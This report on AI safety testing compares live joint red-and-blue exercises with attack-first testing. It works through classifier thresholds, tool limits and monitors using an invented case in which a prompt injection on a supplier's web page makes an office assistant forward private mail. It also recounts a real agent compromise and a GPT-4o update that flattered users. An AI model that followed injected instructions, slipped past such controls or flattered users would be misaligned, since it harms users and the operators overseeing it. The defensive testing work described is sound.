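# Purple teaming: tuning AI safety controls during live attack exercises

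## The controls, the two teams and where purple teaming came from

In purple teaming, the people who attack a system and the people who defend it work side by side to test and repair its defences. The practice comes from computer security. In AI, a red team tries, with the owner's permission, to get harmful answers or actions out of an AI system. A blue team, which builds, monitors and repairs the defences, adjusts them as each attack appears, and the red team then attacks again. In sequential testing, which is more familiar, the red team attacks and reports, and the blue team makes repairs afterwards. Which approach works better depends mainly on what the defenders can change and how fast.

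### One request and the controls it meets

A safety control is a mechanism around or inside an AI system that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour. A deployed system usually has several. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's web page, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) with access to a browser and a mail account.

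The worker's message first goes through an **input classifier**. A classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for harm, and blocks or flags anything that scores above a set threshold. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta offers to developers, looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the system reads, meant to redirect what it does. The worker means no harm, but the supplier's page could contain a prompt injection, so the classifier has to check the page too.

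The next control is the **system prompt**, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The operator might use it to tell the assistant never to send mail outside the company. The model receives it as text, along with the rest of its input, and may or may not follow it.

The model also has **trained refusals**, habits of declining that its developer instilled during training. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the company trained Muse Glimmer, a model it released in August 2026, on curated examples of correct behaviour and then with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal penalised policy violations and favoured helpful replies to legitimate requests. These habits are spread through the model's billions of internal numbers, so nobody can remove one the way they would delete an entry from a list.

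**Limits on tools** apply when the assistant tries to send the email. The operator may allow mail to colleagues only, or require a person to confirm any irreversible action. LlamaFirewall, another of Meta's tools, uses a second, larger model to compare the assistant's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news item on the tool. If hidden text on the supplier's page has led the assistant to try to forward the whole inbox, the second model can detect that this doesn't match the request to "summarise this page".

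An **output classifier** then scores the assistant's response before anyone sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question, which an input classifier is unlikely to catch.

A **monitor** sits behind these controls, watching activity and raising alerts immediately or later. It uses telemetry, meaning the logs, scores and alerts that show defenders what happened. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests that are unremarkable on their own. The last control is **account enforcement**. According to a post reproduced in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI's measures may include disabling an account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones.

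Developers combine these layers because none of them catches everything. Meta's *Llama Protections* warns that no single guardrail prevents all risks and advises developers to use several together. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI describes a similar combination of trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and disruption of threats. It says it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse with each launch since February. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activity.

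Defenders can change some controls far faster than others. Developers rarely publish timings, so the figures below are rough estimates based on what each change involves. They assume an organisation that does not require committee approval for every change.

| Control | How defenders change it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifier | Move the threshold | Minutes |
| | Retrain it on new examples | Hours to days |
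| System prompt | Rewrite the text | Minutes to hours |
| Trained refusals | Train the model further and test it again | Days to weeks |
| Limits on tools | Withdraw a permission | Minutes |
| | Build a new confirmation step | Days |
| Monitor | Adjust an alert rule | Minutes to hours |
| | Collect a new kind of telemetry | Days |
| Account enforcement | Suspend one account | Minutes |
| | Change the rules for suspension | Days or longer |

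One public incident shows how long two of these changes can take. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, rolled out on 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, 27 April, to reduce the harm quickly, and began returning to the previous version of the model on Monday. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

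Changing the prompt took an evening, and swapping the model took about a day. The swap was that quick because the old model was ready to go back into service. Training a better one would have taken longer. No attacker was involved, though that makes little difference to the engineering.

This limits what a joint exercise (one or more live purple teaming sessions) can fix. In an afternoon, the blue team can change thresholds, rewrite the system prompt, withdraw permissions and adjust alert rules. If an attack exposes a weakness in the trained refusals, the team can add a safeguard against it that day but can't remove the weakness itself that quickly.

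### Two rates and the threshold between them

Defenders need at least two numbers to know whether a change has helped. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the controls. If a red team makes 200 attempts and gets the harmful help it wanted in 30 of them, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a control blocks or flags. If a classifier blocks 50 out of 10,000 harmless requests, the rate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

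Both depend heavily on what goes into the test. A classifier tested only on cake recipes will appear to have no false positives. Meta's second version of CyberSec Eval, a set of security tests for language models, therefore includes benign questions that look malicious, many of them about defending computers. It counts how often a model wrongly rejects them.

The attack success rate can be misleading because it measures success per attempt rather than per attacker. At 6% per attempt, someone who tries ten times has about a 46% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Attempts are seldom independent, since people learn from their failures.

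Suppose for simplicity that the classifier in the example above is the only control. It gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything at 0.8 or higher, so the 30 successful attacks all scored below 0.8. The blue team lowers the threshold to 0.6. If 18 of the 30 attacks scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the classifier now stops them, and the attack success rate falls from 15% to 6%. But if 150 harmless requests also scored in that range, the classifier now blocks those too, and the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, which would annoy many users of a busy public service.

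Suppose a control blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold *t*. Let *A(t)* be the share of attacks that score below *t*, and *F(t)* the share of harmless requests that score *t* or more. Lowering *t* never raises *A(t)* or reduces *F(t)*, because everything the old threshold blocked stays blocked. A team can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests only if the band between the old and new thresholds contains attacks and no harmless requests. That happens less often than a team would like, because the two groups use the same words. A pharmacist checking the fatal dose of a painkiller and a person planning a poisoning may type an identical sentence.

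Moving the threshold changes the cutoff but not the scores. To improve both rates at once, the defenders have to change the scores by retraining the classifier or letting it see more of the conversation, which takes longer than moving the threshold.

The rule applies to a single classifier, but it doesn't always hold when comparing whole systems. Meta tested Muse Glimmer and two competitors on Siren AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents resist attacks and how useful they remain. Google's Gemma4-31B had a lower attack success rate than Muse Glimmer (25.6% against 28.4%) but also a lower utility score (90.8 against 94.2), which looks like the usual trade-off. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did worse than Muse Glimmer on both measures, with an attack success rate of 40.3% and a utility score of 92.7. Meta ran the comparison itself, so its model's good results deserve some caution, but it is unsurprising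 that a better-built system can beat a worse one on both security and utility.

### From war games to joint exercises

The team colours come from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game they date to 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to question their own side's assumptions as much as to play the enemy.

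Computer security had borrowed the idea by then. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, used red teams to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired specialists did similar work for other organisations. These red teams typically gave the defenders no warning, which realistically tested whether they would notice an attack but meant they learned what had happened only from the report. Purple teaming developed to fix this by keeping the two sides in contact. The red team can repeat the same attack while the blue team sets up a detector and adjusts it until it catches the attack.

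People disagree about whether purple teaming requires a dedicated team. *What is Purple Teaming?* by Rapid7, which sells security products and services, describes a group of professionals who combine both roles and help the two sides communicate. Miessler, a security writer, thinks a permanent group like this is a sign that something has gone wrong. He argues that red and blue teams should routinely share what they know, and that an organisation whose teams don't talk should fix that instead of hiring a third party to carry messages. He compares the purple function to a marriage counsellor, who can be useful for a while but whose permanent presence would be worrying. His view is the more common one, and "purple team" usually refers to a way of working in which the red and blue teams keep no secrets from each other, rather than to a third team.

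AI developers took up red teaming quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. They complain that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in the model alone and neglect the system around it. In the office worker's example, that would mean testing the trained refusals and skipping nearly everything else. They also want organisations to track each finding, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without this, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They recommend that a dedicated blue team work with the red team for as long as the system exists. These recommendations come close to describing purple teaming, but Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in computer security and do not measure whether AI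 systems end up safer.

### Purple Llama

The name reached a wide AI audience through Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama*, published on 7 December 2023. Llama was Meta's family of openly released language models. Meta said it chose the colour because developers of generative AI need to take both attacking and defensive postures, and it described purple teaming as a collaborative approach to evaluating and reducing risks.

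Meta released a set of tools and tests. CyberSec Eval measured how often a model suggested insecure code or complied with requests to help with a cyberattack. Llama Guard was a classifier for filtering inputs and outputs. A developer could download both and use them alone, and the launch involved no live session in which attackers and defenders worked on the same system. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison complained that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it incorrectly.

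Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) later filled that gap. It introduced LlamaFirewall and Prompt Guard 2, both aimed partly at prompt injection, along with Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text. The release also extended the tests to defence. One new benchmark measured whether AI systems could repair software security flaws automatically, and another, developed with the security company CrowdStrike, measured how useful they were to security operations centre staff.

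Meta still offers the tools, but under the name "Llama Protections", which Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mastering Llama Safety and Guardrails* (2026) identifies as the former Purple Llama. Llama is also no longer Meta's leading model line. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama. Muse Glimmer followed in August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that it was Meta's first open-weights model since Llama 4, which means that anyone can download and run it.

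In its documentation for Llama 4, which ConductAtlas quotes, Meta told developers to deploy Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, a scanner for insecure code. Its documentation for Muse Glimmer mentions none of those tools. There, Meta recommends "additional guardrails", giving the single example of having a person confirm any irreversible action before it happens, and tells developers to do their own safety testing and tuning. There is hardly an alternative with an open model, because Meta cannot change a threshold or rewrite a system prompt once a company has downloaded the model and is running it. The company's own staff therefore have to serve as the blue team.

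## The case for fixing controls during the exercise

Supporters of joint exercises think defenders learn most about an attack while watching it happen. The logs are fresh, the system is still in the state that let the attack through, and the person who ran the attack can answer questions. A blue team that reads about the attack in a report three weeks later has to reconstruct what happened, sometimes on a system that has since changed.

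The best-known procedure for working this way is the *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021) from SCYTHE, a company that sells attack simulation software. Under the framework, the red team explains each attack as it happens, and the defenders show how they detect it and respond.

Consultants who run such exercises say that many alert rules have never been tested against a real attack. According to TrustedSec's *Detection Alchemy*, the people who write these rules often have little experience of attackers' methods, or an outside provider installs them from a stock collection. TrustedSec's consultants instead attack the client's system, find the traces the attack left in the logs, and write the rule from those traces.

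An immediate retest also exposes repairs that don't work. A new rule may contain a typo or look for a field that the logs don't include, and nobody will notice until someone attacks the system again, which happens within minutes in a joint exercise.

In principle, teams also don't have to wait for a report before fixing a control. But according to the web page for the current version of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, "most purple team exercises produce findings, not outcomes", because teams write up the session and file the document away. Putting both teams in one room evidently doesn't guarantee that they will fix the problems they find.

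The people making this case mostly sell purple teaming services or software, and their accounts rest on experience rather than on measured comparisons with sequential testing. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who have attacked more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, write more cautiously that purple teaming may be more effective than a single round of red teaming. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that repeated rounds of attack and retraining reduced many more risks in Microsoft's Phi-3 language models than a single round of training typically can. But the red team attacked finished candidate models between rounds of training, so this is evidence for repeating the cycle and little evidence for fixing controls during an attack.

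### The workflow and who decides

SCYTHE's second version has six steps for the day of the exercise. The coordinator or a threat analyst (someone who studies likely attackers and their methods) describes the attacker and the attack. The group discusses what each defender expects to see. The red team carries out the attack on a shared screen, giving the target and the exact time, and the blue team has a limited time to look for traces of it. If a quick adjustment would make the attack more visible, the blue team makes it and the red team attacks again. The group then moves on to the next attack.

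SCYTHE has since extended the procedure to AI. Its *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4* adds guidance on deciding which parts of an AI system to test. It also covers MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of security risks in applications built on language models.

cph-sec's *Continuous Red Teaming*, a chapter of an online handbook for AI red teams, describes a similar exercise in five phases:

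1. Both teams set a specific objective, such as making an input filter more resistant to jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.
2. The red team attacks while the blue team watches its logs and alerts.
3. The blue team works out why the attack succeeded and changes a control immediately.
4. The red team runs exactly the same attack again.
5. Both teams write down the attack, the defence that worked and the lessons for others.

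The handbook also claims large savings in time and money and describes two successful cases. It gives no source for the figures and doesn't name the organisations, so they can't be treated as evidence, although the handbook's procedure is useful.

Both procedures retest mainly by repeating the attack that led to the change. That test is too narrow for a language model, because an attacker can reword a request in seconds. The workflow below keeps SCYTHE's general order but adds broader retests and a formal decision about each change.

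| Step | Who does it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat and define failure | Threat analyst and both teams | Sponsor |
| Prepare the copy, telemetry, stop rules and a way to undo changes | Blue team, while the red team tries out the attack | Coordinator |
| Announce and run one attack | Red team | Coordinator |
| Compare what each control saw | Blue team, with the red team watching | No decision needed |
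| Find which layer failed | Both teams | Blue team lead |
| Choose the smallest adequate change | Blue team | Blue team lead, for the copy only |
| Retest | Red team runs the attack and its variants; coordinator runs the held-out attacks and regression set | Coordinator |
| Accept, reject or escalate | Both teams present the results | System owner |
| Record the attack, the change and the decision | Coordinator | System owner assigns unfinished work |

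The sponsor is a manager who approves the goals, scope and budget and frees staff from their usual duties. The coordinator runs the session, takes notes and follows up on unfinished work. SCYTHE's framework includes both roles. This report adds the system owner, who is responsible for the live product, because a change to an AI system's filters can affect every user.

cph-sec's checklist asks whether the people in the room have authority to make fixes during the exercise. Without it, they can only write recommendations, and the session turns into sequential testing with more people present. But the blue team lead needs that authority only over the test copy. Someone who has spent the afternoon on a repair is badly placed to judge whether it is good enough for the public, and the same goes for the red teamer who helped design it.

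European banking supervisors separate these roles too. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) covers tests in which hired attackers try to break into the live systems of financial institutions. A control team inside the institution makes the decisions and manages the risks, while a test manager advises the team and can invalidate a test that breaks the rules. According to the ECB, the control team is small, and only its members know about the test within the institution. The team needs the test manager's approval to turn a covert test into a limited joint exercise partway through.

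### Preparing the session

A session needs a goal before the attack starts. GuidePoint Security's *The Case for Purple Teaming* (2025) advises teams to set goals after agreeing on the scope, and to list the weaknesses they already know about, such as broken logs. Without that list, the red team may spend time demonstrating a fault that the blue team has already reported.

SCYTHE suggests choosing the threat by looking at an attacker's intent, capability and opportunity. In the earlier office assistant example, a fraudster who can place text on a supplier's web page has the intent and the opportunity, and needs little skill, so this attack is a sensible first exercise. SCYTHE recommends that newcomers start with less sophisticated attackers and work upwards.

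The teams should also write down which control they expect to respond and who should notice. SCYTHE sees little value in attacks that the defenders already know they can't block. It prefers attacks that should leave a log entry or raise an alert, because these test whether the defenders understand their own system correctly.

"Failure" needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, such as "The assistant sends any text from the inbox to an address outside the company" rather than "The assistant behaves unsafely." Because language models can respond differently to identical input, the definition should also include how many times the red team runs each attack and how many successes count as a failure of the controls. The sponsor then sets limits on the attack success rate after the change and on the false positive rate. The definition and limits need to be in place before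 the first attack, because people who have just spent hours on a repair will find reasons to accept whatever result it gives.

SCYTHE prefers attacking live systems or close equivalents, because that is where the organisation's real staff, tools and procedures are, while cph-sec recommends a pre-production environment. An isolated copy is the better choice for tuning an AI system, since a mistake with a live filter could block thousands of people before anyone noticed. However, a repair tested on an unrealistic copy may fail on the live system. The copy therefore needs the same model version, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds and tool permissions as the live system, with invented accounts and data. Its alerts also need to appear on the screens that staff normally watch.

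Before the session, the blue team checks that the telemetry arrives, and the red team tries the attack on a separate but similar system, as SCYTHE advises. The blue team also saves the current configuration and practises restoring it, because an untested restore may not work when a change goes wrong.

The teams need stop rules as well. The ECB allows a covert test to become a limited joint exercise when continuing as before could affect data, damage assets or disrupt important services, and it requires the control team's leader to suspend the test first. It also plans for a real attack arriving in the middle of the exercise, when the blue team has to drop everything else. For an AI system, reasonable rules would stop the session if:

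- real customer data appears in an answer or a log;
- the system acts on anything outside the copy;
- the model produces material more dangerous than the sponsor has approved;
- the blue team has to deal with a real attack;
- the blue team can't restore the saved configuration.

Anyone present should be able to stop the session, but only the coordinator should restart it. If data or actions have escaped the copy, the coordinator should first get the system owner's agreement.

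All this preparation weakens the claim that joint exercises are fast. SCYTHE says its hands-on exercises last one to three days but typically need two to four weeks of preparation. For a first exercise, the time from deciding to test to making the first repair could easily be as long as in a sequential test. Joint exercises save time after the attack and in later sessions, when the copy, the test sets and the rules already exist.

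### Running one attack and finding the fault

The coordinator announces the attack, and the red team runs it once while everyone watches. *Purple Team Part 2*, an account of a year of exercises by the security company mnemonic, explains why the announcement helps. When mnemonic left the blue team out of some stages, the defenders became stressed and confused, and the exercise turned into ordinary red teaming. Announced exercises were also easier to plan and left more time to improve the defences.

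mnemonic also gave up elaborate attack stories. Its staff had spent a lot of time inventing scenarios that imitated complete intrusions, only to find that the individual tests were largely independent of one another. Testing a single technique gives a clearer result, because the teams know which action each control should have noticed.

The red team gives the exact time of the attack so that the blue team can match it to the logs. The blue team then goes through the controls in the order the attack reached them. For each control, including those that did nothing, the blue team reports the control's input, its score or decision, and whether anyone saw an alert.

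The ECB describes five situations worth replaying after a test. It wrote them for banks, but they work well for finding faults in an AI assistant.

| What the replay shows | Example in an AI assistant | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The logs contain no trace of the attack | Nobody recorded which web pages the assistant read | Telemetry |
| The logs show the attack, but nothing detected it | The page scored below the classifier's threshold | Classifier or alert rule |
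| An alert appeared, but staff mishandled it | An analyst closed it as a false alarm | Staff training or the wording of the alert |
| The defenders responded, but without effect | They suspended one account while the attacker used another | Account enforcement |
| The defenders closed the route too late | They blocked the second email after the first had gone | Limits on tools |

SCYTHE's fourth version has a similar aim. It sorts faults into five types, from gaps in visibility to gaps in procedure, so that the teams know who owns the repair. It also replaces pass and fail with a score from 0, where the defenders see nothing, to 5, where their response is automated and well tuned. The score helps to separate an attack that succeeded unnoticed from one that succeeded but raised an alert within seconds, whereas the attack success rate would count both as successes.

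When an attack succeeds, more than one layer has usually failed, and it is useful to find out which of them had enough information to stop it. For example, if the assistant emails a supplier on instructions it took from a web page, an output classifier that sees only the polite email can't detect the attack, but a control that compares the email with the user's original request can.

The blue team then makes the smallest change that could meet the limits. A small change is easier to undo and less likely to affect harmless requests. The team should also change one thing at a time. If it lowers a threshold and rewrites the system prompt at the same time, a successful retest won't show which change worked, and the organisation may keep both.

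### Testing the change and deciding what to do with it

The red team first repeats the original attack. If it still works, the blue team can go straight back to the diagnosis. If the controls now stop it, that shows only that the change affects this one input.

The red team then tries variants of the attack, which pursue the same aim in different words or formats, to test whether the blue team has caught the method or just one example of it. The blue team may study the variants and adjust the control again, but each adjustment makes the variants a worse test because it fits the control more closely to attacks the team has already seen.

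Held-out attacks get around this. Before the session, the coordinator sets aside some variants without showing them to the blue team, then runs them once the blue team says it has finished. Everything else in the exercise is open to both teams. If the blue team resumes tuning after seeing the results, those attacks are no longer held out, and the next round needs new ones.

The coordinator also runs the regression set, using its old attacks to check whether the change has reopened an earlier weakness and its harmless requests to see how many ordinary users it would block. TrustedSec's consultants remove false positives together with the client's IT staff, who know which odd-looking activity is normal. They also watch for false positives over a period of time rather than just once, which is a good reason to keep observing a new AI filter after the session ends.

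The system owner can then accept the change, reject it or escalate it. A change that meets both limits can go into the organisation's normal release process, with the saved configuration ready to restore if problems arise. If the change misses a limit and the blue team has a better idea, the owner rejects it and the team tries again. Escalation is for decisions that the exercise participants can't make, such as removing a feature, delaying a launch or accepting more blocked users to deal with a serious threat.

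The coordinator records the attack, the versions of the model and controls, every score before and after the change, and the decision with its reasons. Access to this record should be limited because it contains attacks that may still work on the live system. SCYTHE expects a report within about two weeks and asks teams with unfinished work to estimate when they will complete it, but the simpler repairs shouldn't have to wait for the report.

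Keeping records during an exercise takes more work than one might expect. At mnemonic, one team member ended up keeping the records for an entire test. The company moved from a Word table to a spreadsheet with nearly 26 columns, and eventually to software that runs the attacks and logs the times automatically. An AI team can automate much of this from the start because its attacks and harmless requests are mostly text that a program can resubmit.

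Openness also disadvantages the red team, which can't use an attack in a covert test once the defenders have seen it and built a detector for it. SCYTHE acknowledges that red teams complain about this and suggests assigning separate people to the joint exercises, but admits that many organisations can't afford to. A cheaper option is to lend one red teamer to the blue team to prepare attacks that don't depend on the red team's private tools.

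### Telling a tuning fault from a design fault

Tuning suits faults where the control already receives the information it needs but responds to it badly. For example, the threshold may be too high, an alert may go to a mailbox that nobody reads, or the system prompt may not mention attachments. If a modest change stops the held-out attacks without affecting the harmless requests, the teams can be fairly confident that it fixed the fault.

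For a single classifier, suppose the sponsor will tolerate an attack success rate of at most *a* and a false positive rate of at most *f*. Moving the threshold *t* can repair the fault only if some value satisfies both *A(t)* ≤ *a* and *F(t)* ≤ *f*, where *A(t)* is the share of attacks missed and *F(t)* is the share of harmless requests blocked. The blue team can check this in minutes by scoring the test sets once and trying every threshold. If no value works, further tuning of the same threshold would waste the team's time.

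If no suitable threshold can be found, retraining the classifier may still solve the problem without a redesign of the whole system. The case for redesign is stronger when new variants keep getting through after several different repairs. It is stronger still when the attack depends on a permission that the system doesn't need, or when a single success would do unacceptable damage. For example, a filter that misses one attack in a hundred is a poor sole defence for a company's bank account, though it may be adequate for blocking rude poems.

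cph-sec lists three kinds of fault that call for redesign. If an AI system can take risky actions alone, the developers should require a person to confirm them. If outside tools have more access than their job requires, the developers should cut that access and run the tools in isolation. And if the system doesn't separate its instructions from untrusted text well enough, cph-sec recommends using two models. In the usual version of this design, one model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools, while the other can use tools but never sees the text directly.

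Prompt injection often belongs with these design faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that language models struggle to distinguish a system's instructions from the data they process. A classifier can recognise many injections, but the weakness in the model remains, and an attacker only needs to find wording that the classifier misses.

Older forms of computer security have faults like this too. One example from TrustedSec is Kerberoasting, in which an attacker steals data and may be able to work out a password from it. TrustedSec says no product blocks the technique, so its consultants recommend passwords too strong to crack, which make the stolen data useless, and decoy accounts that alert defenders when someone targets them.

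The same thinking applies when an AI model follows a malicious instruction. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes a test of goose, the company's open source AI agent. The red team used a hidden prompt injection to compromise an employee's laptop, and a separate detection and response team quickly identified and contained the simulated attack. Although this was a red team engagement rather than a joint exercise, it shows how a later layer can limit the damage when the model fails.

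### An invented session

The following session and all its numbers are invented. A company is testing the office assistant against a fraudster who hides instructions on a supplier's web page to make the assistant forward private messages.

The red team has prepared 80 variants of the attack. The coordinator shuffles them, gives 40 to the teams for tuning and keeps the other 40 hidden. The teams define failure as any private message leaving the company, and they count a variant as successful if it causes a failure in at least one of three runs. The sponsor will accept a change only if no more than 4 of the 40 hidden variants succeed and the controls wrongly block no more than 30 of 10,000 harmless requests.

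Before any change, 30 of the 40 tuning variants succeeded, an attack success rate of 75%. The logs show that the input classifier scored most of the successful pages below its threshold. The system prompt prohibited the assistant from sending mail outside the company, but the model followed the instructions on the page instead. The mail tool allowed it to write to an outside address, and the monitor raised an alert a minute after the message was sent.

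The blue team starts with the input filter. The team spends 40 minutes reading the 30 successful pages and writing a rule that blocks any page containing certain phrases about forwarding messages. They run the original attack again, and the rule stops it. They then run all 40 tuning variants, and only 2 get past the rule.

The attack success rate has fallen from 75% to 5%. If the session ended here, the teams would probably report a 93% reduction in successful attacks, from 30 to 2. Under the handbook's procedure, they could have stopped even earlier, after the single repeated attack.

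The coordinator now runs the other two sets.

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning variants that pass | 30 of 40 (75%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Held-out variants that pass | Not tested | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 20 of 10,000 (0.20%) | 65 of 10,000 (0.65%) |

The held-out variants pass six times as often as the tuning variants. Both groups came from the same shuffled collection, so the blue team most likely wrote its rule around phrases in the pages it had read. A fraudster who words the instruction differently has a much better chance of succeeding than the first retest suggests.

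The rule still helps. The coordinator divided the variants at random, so about 30 of the held-out ones would probably have passed before the change too. A fall from roughly 30 to 12 is a reduction of about 60%, which is a real improvement but well short of 93%. These percentages are rough because each group had only 40 attacks, but 12 successes is still three times the sponsor's limit.

The change also blocks 45 more harmless requests, taking the total to more than twice the limit. The blue team finds that many of these requests involve newsletters inviting readers to "forward this to a colleague". How much that matters depends on how often people ask the assistant to read newsletters, but the total still exceeds the limit the sponsor set in advance.

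The system owner should therefore reject the rule as a permanent fix, and the blue team should restore the saved configuration in the copy. A stricter rule would probably catch more attacks but block more newsletters, and a looser one would do the reverse. The blue team could retrain the classifier instead, but that would take longer than the session allows, and the team could not reuse the 12 variants as held-out attacks after studying them.

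The blue team can find a better repair in the logs. All the successful attacks, however the fraudster words them, end with the assistant sending a message outside the company. The blue team needs only a few minutes to withdraw the assistant's permission to do that. This would also temporarily stop employees from using the assistant to email suppliers for good reasons, so the team lead escalates the decision to the system owner. The developers can then build a step that shows the user the recipient and the full message and waits for confirmation before sending.

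If the owner agrees, the blue team withdraws the permission in the copy. The red team then repeats the tuning variants and tries to get messages out by other routes, such as a colleague's automatic forwarding. The coordinator runs a new held-out set and the regression set, this time also counting the legitimate emails the assistant can no longer send. The confirmation step will need its own session, because a busy employee may click "send" without reading the message.

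## The case for attacking first and fixing afterwards

In the invented session, the monitor raised an alert a minute after the assistant sent the private message. The people in the room were waiting for it, so the session couldn't show whether an analyst would have opened that alert on an ordinary morning with forty others in the queue. Sequential testing can show this, because the red team can attack without telling the defenders. Keeping attack and repair apart also gives sequential testing its other advantages and its main drawback, which is that known weaknesses stay open while people write them up.

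### From a fixed scope to a retest

*AI security testing*, published by the security nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), sets out the usual order of work. Testers agree on goals and scope, study the system, list the likely threats, write attack scenarios and carry them out. The organisation being tested then ranks the weaknesses, repairs them, estimates the remaining risk and tests again.

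For the office assistant, a sequential test might go like this:

1. The sponsor and the red team agree in writing what the red team may attack, for how long, and what counts as a failure. The assistant, its browser and its mail account are in scope, and the payroll system is not.
2. The developers freeze a version of the system. They record the model version, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds and tool permissions, and change none of them until the attack ends.
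3. The red team attacks on its own and logs every attempt, including the failures.
4. The red team writes a report. For each weakness it gives the steps that exposed it, the likely cause and a suggested repair.
5. The system owner and the developers rank the findings by the damage an attacker could do and how easily someone could repeat the attack.
6. The developers make the repairs in that order, and colleagues who didn't write them review them.
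7. The red team repeats its attacks on the repaired version.

When another company hosts the model, it may update the model halfway through the test. To keep the model frozen, the developers need to request a fixed version if the provider offers one.

Because the findings arrive together, the developers can look for shared causes. If eight of twelve successful attacks depend on the assistant's permission to write to outside addresses, one change to that permission deals with all eight. A joint exercise handles attacks one at a time, so a blue team could easily write several filter rules before anyone noticed the pattern.

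### What the findings turn into

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points where an attacker could reach the system, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an AI agent's memory.

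The last phase is meant to ensure that the test produces more than a document. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says that in the draft released for public comment, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. The blue team adds the attack to its monitoring rules, and developers add it to the automatic tests that run whenever they change the software.

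Suppose the red team reports that hidden text on a supplier's page made the assistant forward an invoice to a stranger. This finding could lead to three pieces of work:

- **Repair:** the developers add a step in which the user confirms the recipient and the message.
- **Detection rule:** the monitor raises an alert when the assistant writes to an address that it first came across on a web page.
- **Regression test:** the malicious page joins the regression set, and the developers rerun it after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

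The three pieces back each other up. If a later update accidentally removes the confirmation step, the regression test should catch it before release. If an attacker finds new wording that fools both the model and a hurried user, the alert can still go off because it depends on the address, not the wording.

According to NeuralTrust, the draft also asked testers to report several measures so that results would stay comparable after a model update. These include the attack success rate, the false positive rate, recall (the share of attacks that a detector catches) and pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds).

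NeuralTrust sells AI security products, and the manual's appendix features one of the company's own attack techniques. The manual is a useful guide to the procedure but gives no results from organisations that have followed it. It addresses a criticism of sequential testing but doesn't show that sequential testing works better than a joint exercise, which could also produce a repair, a detection rule and a regression test from each attack.

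### Defenders who don't know about the test

The fullest official argument for secrecy comes from European financial regulation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on how well financial firms withstand IT failures and attacks, requires some firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. In these tests, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, the European Commission says the tests should be covert because security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

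This is the Commission's judgement, given without figures, but it is hard to dispute. An analyst who knows that an attack will arrive at 2.15 p.m. will look for it then, whereas a covert test shows whether the alert reached anyone, whether that person took it seriously and whether the right colleague heard about it in time.

Attacking first can also reveal an overreaction, which few people would think to look for in a joint exercise. In its guidance on purple teaming, the ECB treats it as a reason to reveal the test if an unwarned blue team starts to contain an attack in a way that would disrupt important services, or calls the police. These reactions are also findings, since a real attack might provoke them too. For example, an analyst who suspects that someone has hijacked the AI office assistant might switch it off for the entire company.

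Secrecy matters much less for controls that work automatically. A classifier gives a malicious page the same score whether or not the blue team knows about the test, and a withdrawn permission blocks the same actions either way. Warning the defenders affects the result only where people have to act, such as by reading alerts, suspending accounts or confirming an email. A developer whose product relies almost entirely on filters therefore learns little extra from a covert test, while a company with a staffed monitoring desk could learn a great deal.

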